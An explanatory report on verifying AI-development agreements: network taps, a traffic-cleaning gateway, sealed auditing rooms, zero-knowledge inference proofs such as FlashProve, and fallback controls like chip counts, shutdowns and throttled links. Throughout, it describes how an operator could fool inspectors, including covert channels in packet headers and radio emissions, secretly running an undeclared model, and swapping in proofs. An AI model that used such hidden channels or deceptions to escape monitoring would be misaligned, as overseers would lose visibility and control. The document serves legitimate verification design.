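Pods suit inference because the heaviest traffic stays among the few hundred accelerators running the model. Training, by contrast, requires many pods to exchange results continually. Cankaya puts the capacity of a single pod's links to other pods at about 205 terabits per second, far too much to store. The proposal is to put a splitter on each of the 256 links and have an optical switch connect one at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. This would capture only about 0.01% of the traffic, but each captured piece is a large block of numbers that practically no other computation would produce, so the operator would have to show which declared job it came from.

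Even sampling fails where chips communicate over copper wire, because splitters work only on light. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in one of its racks with copper, and larger groups are coming. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod, using optics that are unusually hard to tap. An entire training run could take place inside such a pod without its traffic passing through a tap at the pod's edge. Cankaya expects that recording copper links would require help from chip or switch manufacturers and at least a year before production could begin.

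Baker and colleagues are less confident about taps than Cankaya. In their view, the strongest version would record everything that individual chips exchange, which would require redesigning proprietary links that carry terabytes per second. Taps farther from the chips would record less of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues would perhaps use them only to supplement re-runs. They also want inspectors to be able to tell from the recorded data that the chips ran the declared code and nothing else, which they call an unsolved problem. Cankaya mainly asks whether every outgoing byte has a declared source. That question is easier, and it is the right one to ask about an operator who sells B's answers to outside customers, but it is less useful against an operator who trains a hidden model and keeps it in the building.

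### The Secure Gateway Device

An ordinary tap copies hidden messages but doesn't remove them. Each packet has a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header with delivery information such as addresses. Senders can choose some of the header's contents freely. For instance, when a data center opens a connection, it picks a temporary port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits of a secret message. In the other direction, a customer who switched between two port numbers while sending 1,000 requests per second could pass about 10 megabytes of hidden instructions to the site each day.

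The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a tap that also cleans the traffic. It sits between the point where the site decrypts incoming data and the site's internal network. Large sites would use many, perhaps one per pod.

A component called an active warden cleans the traffic. It sets unused bits to zero, replaces freely chosen header values with random ones, and keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right place. It also buffers packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too. A second processor then hashes only the payloads, so the operator does not have to store the headers.

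The random values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one party supplied them alone, it could use them to send messages of its own. The two parties therefore generate them jointly. Each side's number generator commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random if either side chose at random. The generators do this in bulk ahead of time, so packets aren't delayed.

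The inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The operator has no reason to trust it, so a splitter on its output gives the operator a copy of every hash to check. The hashes then pass through the operator's timing device, which prevents the processor from signaling through small delays. The inspector has no reason to trust that device, so a second splitter lets the inspector's equipment confirm that the hashes came out unchanged. The splitters are the only components that both parties need to trust. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

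The operator also risks the inspector guessing the text behind a hash. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash all 200,000 in advance and read every answer by looking up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. A chip built for the purpose might compute 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. Setting (2 × 10⁵)ⁿ equal to that number gives n ≈ 3.9, so the chip could try every sequence of three tokens but not every sequence of four. Real text is more predictable. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, the limit rises to almost seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing packets in groups of about 100.

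Cankaya and colleagues expect existing hardware to be fast enough. The natural choice is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The team estimates that twelve hashing circuits could process 410 gigabits per second and would fill about 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Other researchers have built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second, but those were meant for a single owner who trusted the device. Cankaya's team has only simulated its warden, in software that processed about 39 megabits per second. The team thinks a small demonstration would cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months.

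The finished device would have to be very reliable because it would sit on the only route in or out. In the research note, Cankaya estimates that a pod selling 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, revenue that would stop if the tap failed.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

The taps send out only hashes, but the auditing environment has to work with customers' text and the model's weights in readable form. Some of its machines belong to the inspector, which may be a rival government that wants to steal this data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this environment could matter, whereas a slow leak from the operator's own servers would do little harm to verification. The auditing environment could be as small as three server racks, so it is practical to guard it far more strictly than the rest of the site.

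The inspector's requests enter over a one-way fiber link. It has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end, so the machines inside cannot reply over it. The operator also uses a splitter to check the link for light traveling in the wrong direction.

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different sources. Splitters give them all the same data. Each set is cut off from the outside, and equipment compares their verdicts before anything leaves. The verdict is short and strictly determined by the data, so the inspector's machine can't add a stolen secret without causing a mismatch. On its way out, the verdict passes through the operator's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back to remove anything hidden in the light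 itself. The inspector receives a copy to check that the content has not changed.

A small leak remains because the inspector could program its machine to give a wrong verdict, and so block the release, depending on what the machine finds. Whether the release is blocked would then give the inspector one bit of information about those findings. The parties would have to agree on how many wrong verdicts to tolerate before someone investigates.

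Re-running a large model also requires fast accelerators, and the inspector may have none that it trusts. Simulating them on simpler hardware would be slow, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that it multiplies the cost by about 10,000. Cankaya would instead divide the work between a small, simple computer that the inspector trusts and a powerful, untrusted accelerator. The trusted computer gives the accelerator the recorded question but not the recorded answer, so even a sabotaged accelerator can match the record only by doing the computation.

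Nuclear inspectors developed a similar method for examining warheads. One system, CIVET, analyzes a weapon's radiation behind a barrier and shows the inspectors only whether the weapon passed. CIVET depends on one set of simple hardware that both countries accept. The auditing environment also reports only a short verdict, but it gives each party its own machine.

Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, a "trusted cluster" that could be outside the data center. The inspector would provide and run the computers, while the operator would supervise their use and control everything that left the building. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every data center, because each additional room could leak. But operators would have to send their data off site. Cankaya prefers to keep the data on site, so that not even an encrypted copy leaves, and treats the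 choice as one for governments to make.

### Storage, encryption and compression

An operator who may have to produce any piece of traffic must keep all of it. Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a site with 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million tokens per second. A year of outgoing traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes, and the hashes would fill another 200 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The estimate is pessimistic because they assumed that each token travels in its own packet and that the data isn't compressed.

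Traffic inside the site is harder to store. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap near the chips could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Cankaya proposes hashing everything on the storage network but keeping the original data only until inspectors have had a chance to check it. On the links between accelerators, the recording equipment would store its own small samples.

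Customer privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the drives. Some AI services promise customers that they keep no logs or that they erase every conversation immediately. An operator would break that promise by keeping a year of readable traffic for the inspectors. Cankaya notes that the law on keeping such data varies from case to case.

Encryption usually doesn't prevent auditors from checking recorded traffic. Most sites decrypt customers' requests before passing them to the accelerators, so a tap behind that point records readable text. If the internal network is also encrypted, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the operator saves the keys and hands them over in the auditing environment. Trusted execution environments are the exception, because they are designed to keep the keys from the operator. If those keys disappear at the end of a session, nobody can read the recorded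 traffic.

The privacy feature that supporters of attestation want to build on could therefore make taps useless. In early 2026 this affected few sites. According to Cankaya, most advanced AI still ran on unencrypted internal networks, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between accelerators. But NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting everything. Cankaya replies that taps also protect customers, because they would record any attempt by the operator to copy customers' data out of the building. This should reassure customers who fear that a dishonest operator will sell their data, but it doesn't help those who don't want the operator to read it at all.

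Compression makes little difference to the audit. The hash covers the bytes as they crossed the cable, so the operator has to keep the compressed version or be able to reproduce it exactly. Compression is more useful to an operator trying to smuggle out B's answers. Nearly all of the 250 bytes that normally carry one token are formatting, and the token's ID number alone fits in two to four bytes, so a hidden channel could carry B's answers at about a hundredth of the usual data rate.

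### Work that never crosses a tap

Taps work best against the most obvious use of B, answering people outside the building. They work less well when the results stay inside. For example, the operator might use B to write software for its own servers or prepare training data for its next model, and nothing B produced would need to cross the outer link in its original form. Taps around the pods would record some of this, because the results would have to move to other machines, but they would record nothing if the whole job took place within one pod.

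Cankaya and colleagues are most concerned about a long secret computation that ends in a message short enough to hide anywhere, perhaps only a yes or a no. They doubt that any device could stop single bits from getting out, and conclude that inspectors must also check how busy the chips are.

An operator might bypass the cables and send data through the radio waves that electronics give off, or through their effects on the power lines that feed them. In published experiments, one of the fastest methods sent about 1,000 bits per second from a computer's memory chips to a receiver three meters away. At that speed, Cankaya points out, a single question and answer would take minutes, which is far too slow for a commercial service but fast enough for a short message. Cankaya would drown out the radio signals with noise and filter the power lines, aiming to keep such leaks below a few thousand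 bits per second rather than eliminate them. According to the working paper, suitable filters exist only as specialized products assembled largely by hand, so someone would have to design a version for mass production.

This whole approach therefore depends on controlling the building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cables and the outer perimeter, along with surprise inspections of the splitters and one-way links. Rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on whether a wall has a hole than on whether a chip has a hidden flaw. But they would have to accept each other's sensors, and perhaps guards, inside some of their most valuable facilities for as long as the agreement lasted.

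## The case for cryptographic proofs of which model answered

Re-running an answer requires the weights, so Cankaya's plan needs a sealed room where the inspector's machines can use them without leaking them. Attestation keeps the weights inside the chip but makes inspectors depend on the manufacturer. Supporters of cryptographic proofs want to avoid both problems. The operator would run model A on its own machines and compute a file, called a proof, that it could not feasibly produce unless A's weights gave the recorded answer. Inspectors would check the proof on their own computers, with software they could write themselves. The weights would stay with the operator, and neither side would have to trust the other's equipment with its secrets.

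In *Sable*, a paper from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) argues that only a proof gives a guarantee that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and can be checked later by anyone, without the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs as a possible part of a "toolkit" for verifying that companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

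### How a run becomes a set of equations

The operator first commits to A's weights. These systems use commitments that let the operator prove statements about numbers it keeps hidden. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because checking it requires hashing the data again, and the inspector never sees the weights. The operator also commits to the trace, the record of every intermediate result in the run. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's trace contains about 600 billion numbers.

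Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a method that checks a whole multiplication at one random point. Suppose the input X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights W have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the multiplication is correct, this equation holds for every number z:

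19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³ = (1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z)

The left side uses the entries of Y, and the right side uses the columns of X and the rows of W. At z = 10, both sides equal 54,539. If the operator had changed the 43 to 44, the left side would be 54,639. A false Y could satisfy the equation for at most three values of z, so a random z from a very large range will almost certainly expose it. Real matrices have millions of entries, so a false product could satisfy the equation for more values of z, but the range can be much larger too. Solberg picks random points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false product with 16 million entries would pass with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

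The test also takes much less computation than the multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while computing both sides of the equation takes only a few million.

The operator must commit to Y before it learns z. If it knew z would be 10, it could raise the 43 by 1 and lower the 22 by 10, and the two errors would cancel. The inspector could wait for the commitment and then send z, but most systems compute z from a hash of the commitments, which is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The operator can't predict the hash of data it hasn't yet fixed, and the finished proof is a single file that the inspector can check without exchanging more messages with the operator.

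The inspector also has to know that the hidden numbers in these equations are the ones the operator committed to. Solberg's system applies an error-correcting code to the numbers before hashing them, so that changing even one original number changes more than half of the encoded ones. The inspector can then detect a substitution with near certainty by opening a modest number of random positions.

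Other steps need different equations. To prove a square root, Wang has the operator supply a whole number r and show that r² is at most the original number and (r + 1)² is larger. For more complicated functions, many systems prove that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Proof systems also do their arithmetic with remainders, like the hours on a clock. In Solberg's system, numbers start again from zero at about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a language model reach half that size. An operator could commit fraud by using an equation that holds only because a number wrapped around. Solberg prevents this by proving that every quantity stays within limits, as well as proving the equations.

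Finally, the operator proves that the weights match the commitment and that each step's input is the previous step's output, so the proof covers every step from the prompt to the answer.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers judge a proof system by three properties. In an inspection, the statement to prove might be that the committed weights produce answer y when given prompt x.

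Completeness means that the inspector accepts the proof whenever the statement is true and the operator follows the procedure. Without it, an honest operator could appear to be cheating. In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) aims for an honest service to fail on at most about one response in a million.

Soundness means that if the statement is false, an operator with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the inspector to accept it. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the underlying interactive proof. The error must be this small because a dishonest operator can try repeatedly in private and submit only a successful attempt. Song's default settings allow for 2⁶⁴ tries.

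Zero knowledge means that the inspector learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal definition requires a program that can imitate the proofs convincingly without knowing the weights, provided it controls the random choices. If the imitations look the same as real proofs, the real proofs cannot contain usable information about the weights. But Song points out that if honest proofs sometimes fail because of rounding deep inside the model, each failure leaks something about hidden numbers, and an attacker could collect many failures.

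### From minutes per proof to tokens per second

In 2024, the zkLLM system produced proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest models, each proof took about 803 seconds on a GPU, thousands of times longer than running the model. The proofs also did not establish the exact arithmetic of the model that customers used.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved all the tokens of an answer instead of a single token or one part of the calculation. The system proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts that fit many kinds of model, which would help inspectors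 because companies change their designs often.

By August 2026, the company Attestable was reporting speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, noze's analysis of the launch, notes that Attestable had not named its proof system. Outsiders therefore could not examine the system's soundness, which matters more to an inspector than its speed.

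An open-source system called VerInf had already generated a proof for a much larger model, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves the same model, Maverick, on one H100. Anthropic worked with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In some of its layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 groups of weights, called experts, and one further group processes every token, so each token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves the calculations that took place and the router's choices, so the computation needed depends mainly on the 17 billion parameters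 used. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate results and the chosen experts, but not the model's overall design, according to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a report for a Chinese technology site.

FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second when it handles requests in batches, but only about 17 when it handles them one at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each takes 221 to 226 seconds. Larger batches run slightly faster but unreliably on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights don't fit on that GPU, so the machine needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory and loads the weights onto the GPU a few layers at a time.

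Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking one takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds with one. An inspector therefore does not need a GPU or a large computer.

Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit exists because every proof opens a few positions in the encoded weights, and the random numbers that disguise the weights stop protecting them after too many openings. Once a commitment reaches its limit, the operator has to make another, and inspectors would want evidence that it covers the same model.

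Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving in the main comparison, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load the team tested. The baseline was Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used serving program. According to 孙, the comparison covers only the prefill phase. Generating tokens one by one usually takes more GPU time, so the ratio would probably be lower when most of the work is generating a long answer.

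By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that the first token of the answer was the model's highest-scoring choice. This would be a poor test for model B, because many models would begin an answer with the same word. Another setting checks every token of a stored answer with no measurable increase in proving time, but Solberg notes that it applies a looser test than the highest-scoring choice. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random selection that many services use to vary their answers. If an operator cuts an answer short, the shortened version still passes as complete.

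The text can be at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and many ordinary conversations. Solberg's system handles up to 16,384 tokens and proves the whole answer, including the sampling and the point where it stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own serving software. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

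### The model that the proof describes

Ordinary AI servers use floating-point numbers, which they round after almost every step. The last digits of a result can depend on the software or on how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs exact rules, so FlashProve uses an integer version of Maverick. FlashProve starts from a public copy that stores each weight in 4 bits, converts its calculations to whole numbers, and replaces some functions with lookup tables.

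These changes affect the model's output. Solberg reports that the most likely next token in FlashProve's integer model differed from that in the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Solberg's own integer model differed from its original at 13.7% of positions. For two of the models Solberg tested, the integer version scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

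A site that serves the floating-point model therefore can't always prove its honest answers with the integer version. The operator would have to switch its customers to the integer version and accept any loss in quality or speed.

### Mathematical proofs about the proof system

A mistake in the design could let a false statement pass, and few people could find it by reading the code. FlashProve's team therefore stated and proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) adds that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

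These guarantees apply to the protocol as the team wrote it in Lean. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs), and the team does not promise that they agree. Someone still has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof. Inspectors could use the slow verifier for important results.

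The program that creates the proofs, called the prover, has not itself been formally verified. This poses little risk to inspectors, because a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. The risk is greater for the operator, because a bug in the prover could cause proofs of true statements to fail or reveal part of the model's weights.

### Proofs per GPU per day

A day has 86,400 seconds. If a batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, one H100 completes about 387 batches in a day:

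86,400 ÷ 223 × 24 ≈ 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens

At 803 seconds per proof, zkLLM would have produced about 108 proofs per GPU per day. FlashProve's daily count is about 86 times higher, but the comparison is rough because the models, GPUs and text lengths differ. Maverick has about 30 times as many parameters as zkLLM's largest model but uses only slightly more for each token.

A day's proofs from one GPU would fill about 175 gigabytes, and two or three processor cores could check them as fast as they arrived. But producing the proofs takes 72 times as much compute as serving the requests, so the hypothetical site with 10,000 accelerators would need another 720,000 to prove everything it did. To prove one request in 10,000, it would need only about 72. Those 72 GPUs would produce roughly 670,000 proofs a day and use up a commitment in about three and a half weeks.

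Proving only a sample is workable because the operator can answer first and prove later, on separate machines. A customer may act on a tampered answer before the proof arrives, but the delay matters little to inspectors looking for a pattern over weeks or months, as long as the operator cannot choose which answers to prove. How much inspectors can certify from a day's sample depends on how often the operator cheats and how they pick the requests.

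### Opening random parts of the trace

A full proof covers every step of a run, but some researchers reduce the computation by checking only a few steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to the whole trace of the run in a tree of hashes. The inspector then follows a few random paths from the answer back to the prompt, and the operator reveals only the entries along those paths. The operator does almost no work beyond the run itself. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger.

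Anchuri and colleagues accept weaker soundness in return. An operator who tampers with a small part of the trace may go undetected because no path touches that part. They therefore recommend the method for cases where an operator answers many queries and faces a penalty if caught, much like Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary. Their security argument also requires that models that behave differently leave clearly different traces. They tried several ways of forging a trace in tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and detected all of them. But the security argument gives less assurance about a fine-tuned variant that behaves almost exactly like A.

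Song's *FlashProve-Next* combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. Despite its name, it has no connection to Anthropic's team. The operator serves its usual floating-point model and saves some intermediate results. Later it proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct within a permitted rounding error. If at least a fraction σ of the work is false, k independent checks all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half and 105 checks, that bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough that cheating would remain unlikely to succeed even after 2⁶⁴ private attempts.

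Song's guarantee does not cover smaller amounts of cheating. At the default settings, it does not rule out a provider skipping just under half of the computation in every response, or replacing just under half of the tokens. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

At the hypothetical site, whether the operator can exploit this weakness depends on how it uses B. If B writes a complete answer, nearly all the computation is wrong, and the checks should catch it when the inspector picks that request. If A and B take turns writing the tokens of one answer, B could stay below the threshold, but the operator would have to keep both models loaded and do more than half of the work honestly. Song's prototype is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with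 0.6 billion parameters, and the zero-knowledge argument for its newest version was still incomplete.

### What a valid proof does not rule out

Even a perfect proof covers only one answer. The operator could supply a proof for every answer that model A gave and still run model B between A's jobs. Anthropic's team acknowledges a similar limit for training. 孙 reports that proofs can show that a company performed certain inference but can't rule out that it also trained other models.

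A proof also doesn't show where or when the work took place. Song says the claim is about possessing a correct trace, "not about which GPU executed what". The operator could run A at another site, or a week later, and present the proof as evidence about the declared chips. This would cost at least as much as running A honestly, which discourages a provider who cheats to save money, but an operator who wants B's capabilities may accept the expense.

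This creates another way to deceive inspectors. Suppose a customer sends a question addressed to model A, and model B answers it. The operator later gives the same question to A, logs A's answer, and proves that A produced it. The proof is valid, but the customer never received that answer. A customer who wanted B's answer would have no reason to report the difference.

Inspectors also need to know which model the operator committed to. A zero-knowledge commitment hides its contents, so an operator could commit to B and call it A. For a public model such as Maverick, inspectors can compute the commitment from their own copy and compare the two, if the commitment uses no secret random numbers, as in Solberg's system. For a secret model, someone has to connect the commitment to the model that a regulator approved. In one possibility Constantin describes, independent evaluators demand proofs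 during their safety tests to confirm that they are testing the model the company serves. The regulator would then approve a particular commitment instead of a model name.

### Adding proofs to the other checks

Supporters can reply that other checks could cover the gaps that proofs leave. The inspector could pick one of the network tap's hashes at random and require the operator to prove that A produced the text behind it. An answer that B sent to a customer would have a hash but no valid proof. The operator could no longer substitute a different answer, because the tap would have recorded the hash of what the customer received.

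In Cankaya's audit, a cryptographic proof would replace the re-run of the model. The weights, which are the most valuable secret, would then not have to enter the auditing room, where the two sides' machines work side by side. But the room would still contain customers' text, because whoever checks a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the answer. The operator could avoid showing the text by also proving that the text matches the tap's hash.

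Hashing would probably add little to the proving time. Solberg built equations for a common hash function, BLAKE3, and proved them in 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte step. At Cankaya's estimate of 250 bytes per token, a request of 1,024 tokens needs about 4,000 steps, or 11 milliseconds, plus the time to commit to the extra numbers. The tap would have to use the same hash function, and the proof would have to reproduce the packet formatting exactly. The larger obstacle is that the recorded answer must come from the exact integer model in the proof, so the operator would have to change how it serves customers before the first audit.

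Taps and proofs together would still miss work whose results stay inside the building, so inspectors would need capacity checks to find out whether the chips had time left for it. Proofs could help with those checks by establishing a minimum amount of declared work. 孙 describes a proposal from Anthropic that would let a regulator demand proofs of the inference a company performed over a given period, to support a rule that reserves chips for serving models instead of training stronger ones. To infer that little capacity remained for B, inspectors would also need to know how much work the site's chips could do and that the proven work had run on them.

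## The case for simpler controls until finer checks are ready

Attestation, network taps and cryptographic proofs would let inspectors check a data center while it keeps running, but none of them is yet reliable against a determined government. Some researchers would therefore start with controls that need little new technology. Inspectors would count chips and question staff, technicians would slow the links between groups of chips, and the operator would switch off whatever nobody could check.

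*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives detailed reasons for doubting the finer checks. Scher and Thiergart think governments with the political will could probably verify many agreements, even soon. But most of the technical methods need years of research first, and until then inspectors would often need greater access to make up for the missing technology.

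### Why a known data center is hard to check

Scher and Thiergart asked how inspectors could confirm that a known data center is not part of a large training run. Training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic, so a chip's individual operations don't reveal which it is doing. Inspectors have to show that other work used most of the chip time, which Scher and Thiergart judged difficult.

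Inspectors would learn the most from re-running samples of the declared work, because this can confirm which model ran and on what data. But the re-run must happen in a facility that both sides trust not to leak code and weights, which rival governments might guard as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The two sides might need years of joint work to be confident that the facility's chips had no hidden weakness.

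Inspectors could instead measure the chips from outside, through their power consumption, network traffic or how busy they are. Researchers have built classifiers for this, but have not tested them against anyone trying to deceive them. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, training keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%. A government could make training look like inference by running it at half speed, if it were willing to wait twice as long. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code briefly while they measure an approved job. Later readings would have to stay close to those measurements, and inspectors would need to see the code again whenever the site introduced a new kind of job.

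Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous training run needs, and distributed training lets several small sites train the same model. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

They say inference is also difficult to monitor, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights from leaving a data center and watch that building closely. This could contain a model that its developer wants to protect, but it would do little to stop an operator from running the unauthorized model B, whose weights the operator already has.

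### Objections that later designs answer

The objection about needing a mutually trusted facility has weakened most. In Cankaya's auditing room, each side would use its own machines, and zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the re-runs.

The other objections mostly remain. A government can still try to disguise its power use and traffic, and no inspection equipment can stop algorithms from improving. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements.

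### Counting the chips and questioning the staff

Physical inspection could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and check each one's unique identifier, and they think this could be ready within a year. Cameras pointed at the chips would then show whether anyone added, removed or altered one. Both sides would also watch the gates that equipment passes through, as inspectors did under the START nuclear arms treaty. Seals like those nuclear inspectors use would show whether anyone had opened a server case.

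At the hypothetical site, an accurate count of accelerators would reveal undeclared ones, but it would not reveal a model B that alternated with model A on the declared ones.

Inspectors could learn much more by working inside the AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's leading AI companies and read-only access to their internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and inspectors could have AI agents search the material for violations. The article argues that whole-lab inspection requires no new inventions and could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop finer tools.

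These inspectors would have a better chance of finding B than someone counting chips, because people have to install a model, connect customers to it and keep it running, and any of them might talk or write a message that an inspector reads. But most of the records would come from the organization under inspection, and a government could give the work to a small team that avoided the usual systems.

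The inspectors would also see nearly all of the company's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little, because states can already steal these secrets through bribery, coercion and hacking. That may be true of research methods, but customers have more to lose because their private conversations pass through the same machines.

### Switching the site off

Scher and Thiergart would disconnect a site from its main and backup power supplies so that its chips can't run any model. Inspectors would confirm this from the site's power draw, from what they know about its generators, and perhaps with thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this too could be ready in under a year. Cutting power is the only simple control certain to stop B, but it also stops A and any ordinary computing on the same supply, so they see it as a measure for emergencies or transitional periods.

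A shutdown would cost a lot compared with the size of the violation. B uses 2% of the hypothetical site's chip time, and a shutdown would also stop the other 98%. Cankaya's illustrative figure was $100,000 a day in sales per pod. At that rate, the site, with roughly 40 pods, would lose about $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year.

A treaty might nevertheless have to begin this way. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise in the field, argues this in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Because the technical tools aren't ready, a treaty signed in December 2026 to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centers could reopen once the verification tools were ready. On this view, developing the tools also makes a treaty more likely, because countries would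 give up less by signing one.

Some proposals would keep the restrictions for much longer. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a verified international slowdown. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote it, lists possible rivals in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, including an indefinite halt to frontier development ("Plan S") and international limits on each country's stock of AI chips. Tom Davidson had warned that Plan A would leave governments with many chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan that limited computing power itself would address this and be easier to enforce. A smaller stock of chips would leave less computing power for B, but it would not show whether B was running.

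### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a control that leaves the chips running. Each pod of chips keeps its fast internal connections, but data moves between pods very slowly. The connections between pods are fast enough for questions and answers, but too slow for the results that pods exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and by camera, without reading any code.

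Their example uses pods of 128 NVIDIA H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In a common form of large-scale training, each pod processes different data and then shares its gradients, which are proposed changes to every weight. At two bytes per gradient, a pod has to send about 810 gigabytes after each batch of data and receive the same amount. A batch takes 6.2 seconds:

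810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

Text needs far less capacity. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which corresponds to 40,000 for a pod of 128:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes, or 85 KB, per second

Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as text. Training methods designed for slow connections narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that such methods could cut both the frequency and the size of the exchanges by a factor of 100, which would reduce the required capacity to about 13 megabytes per second.

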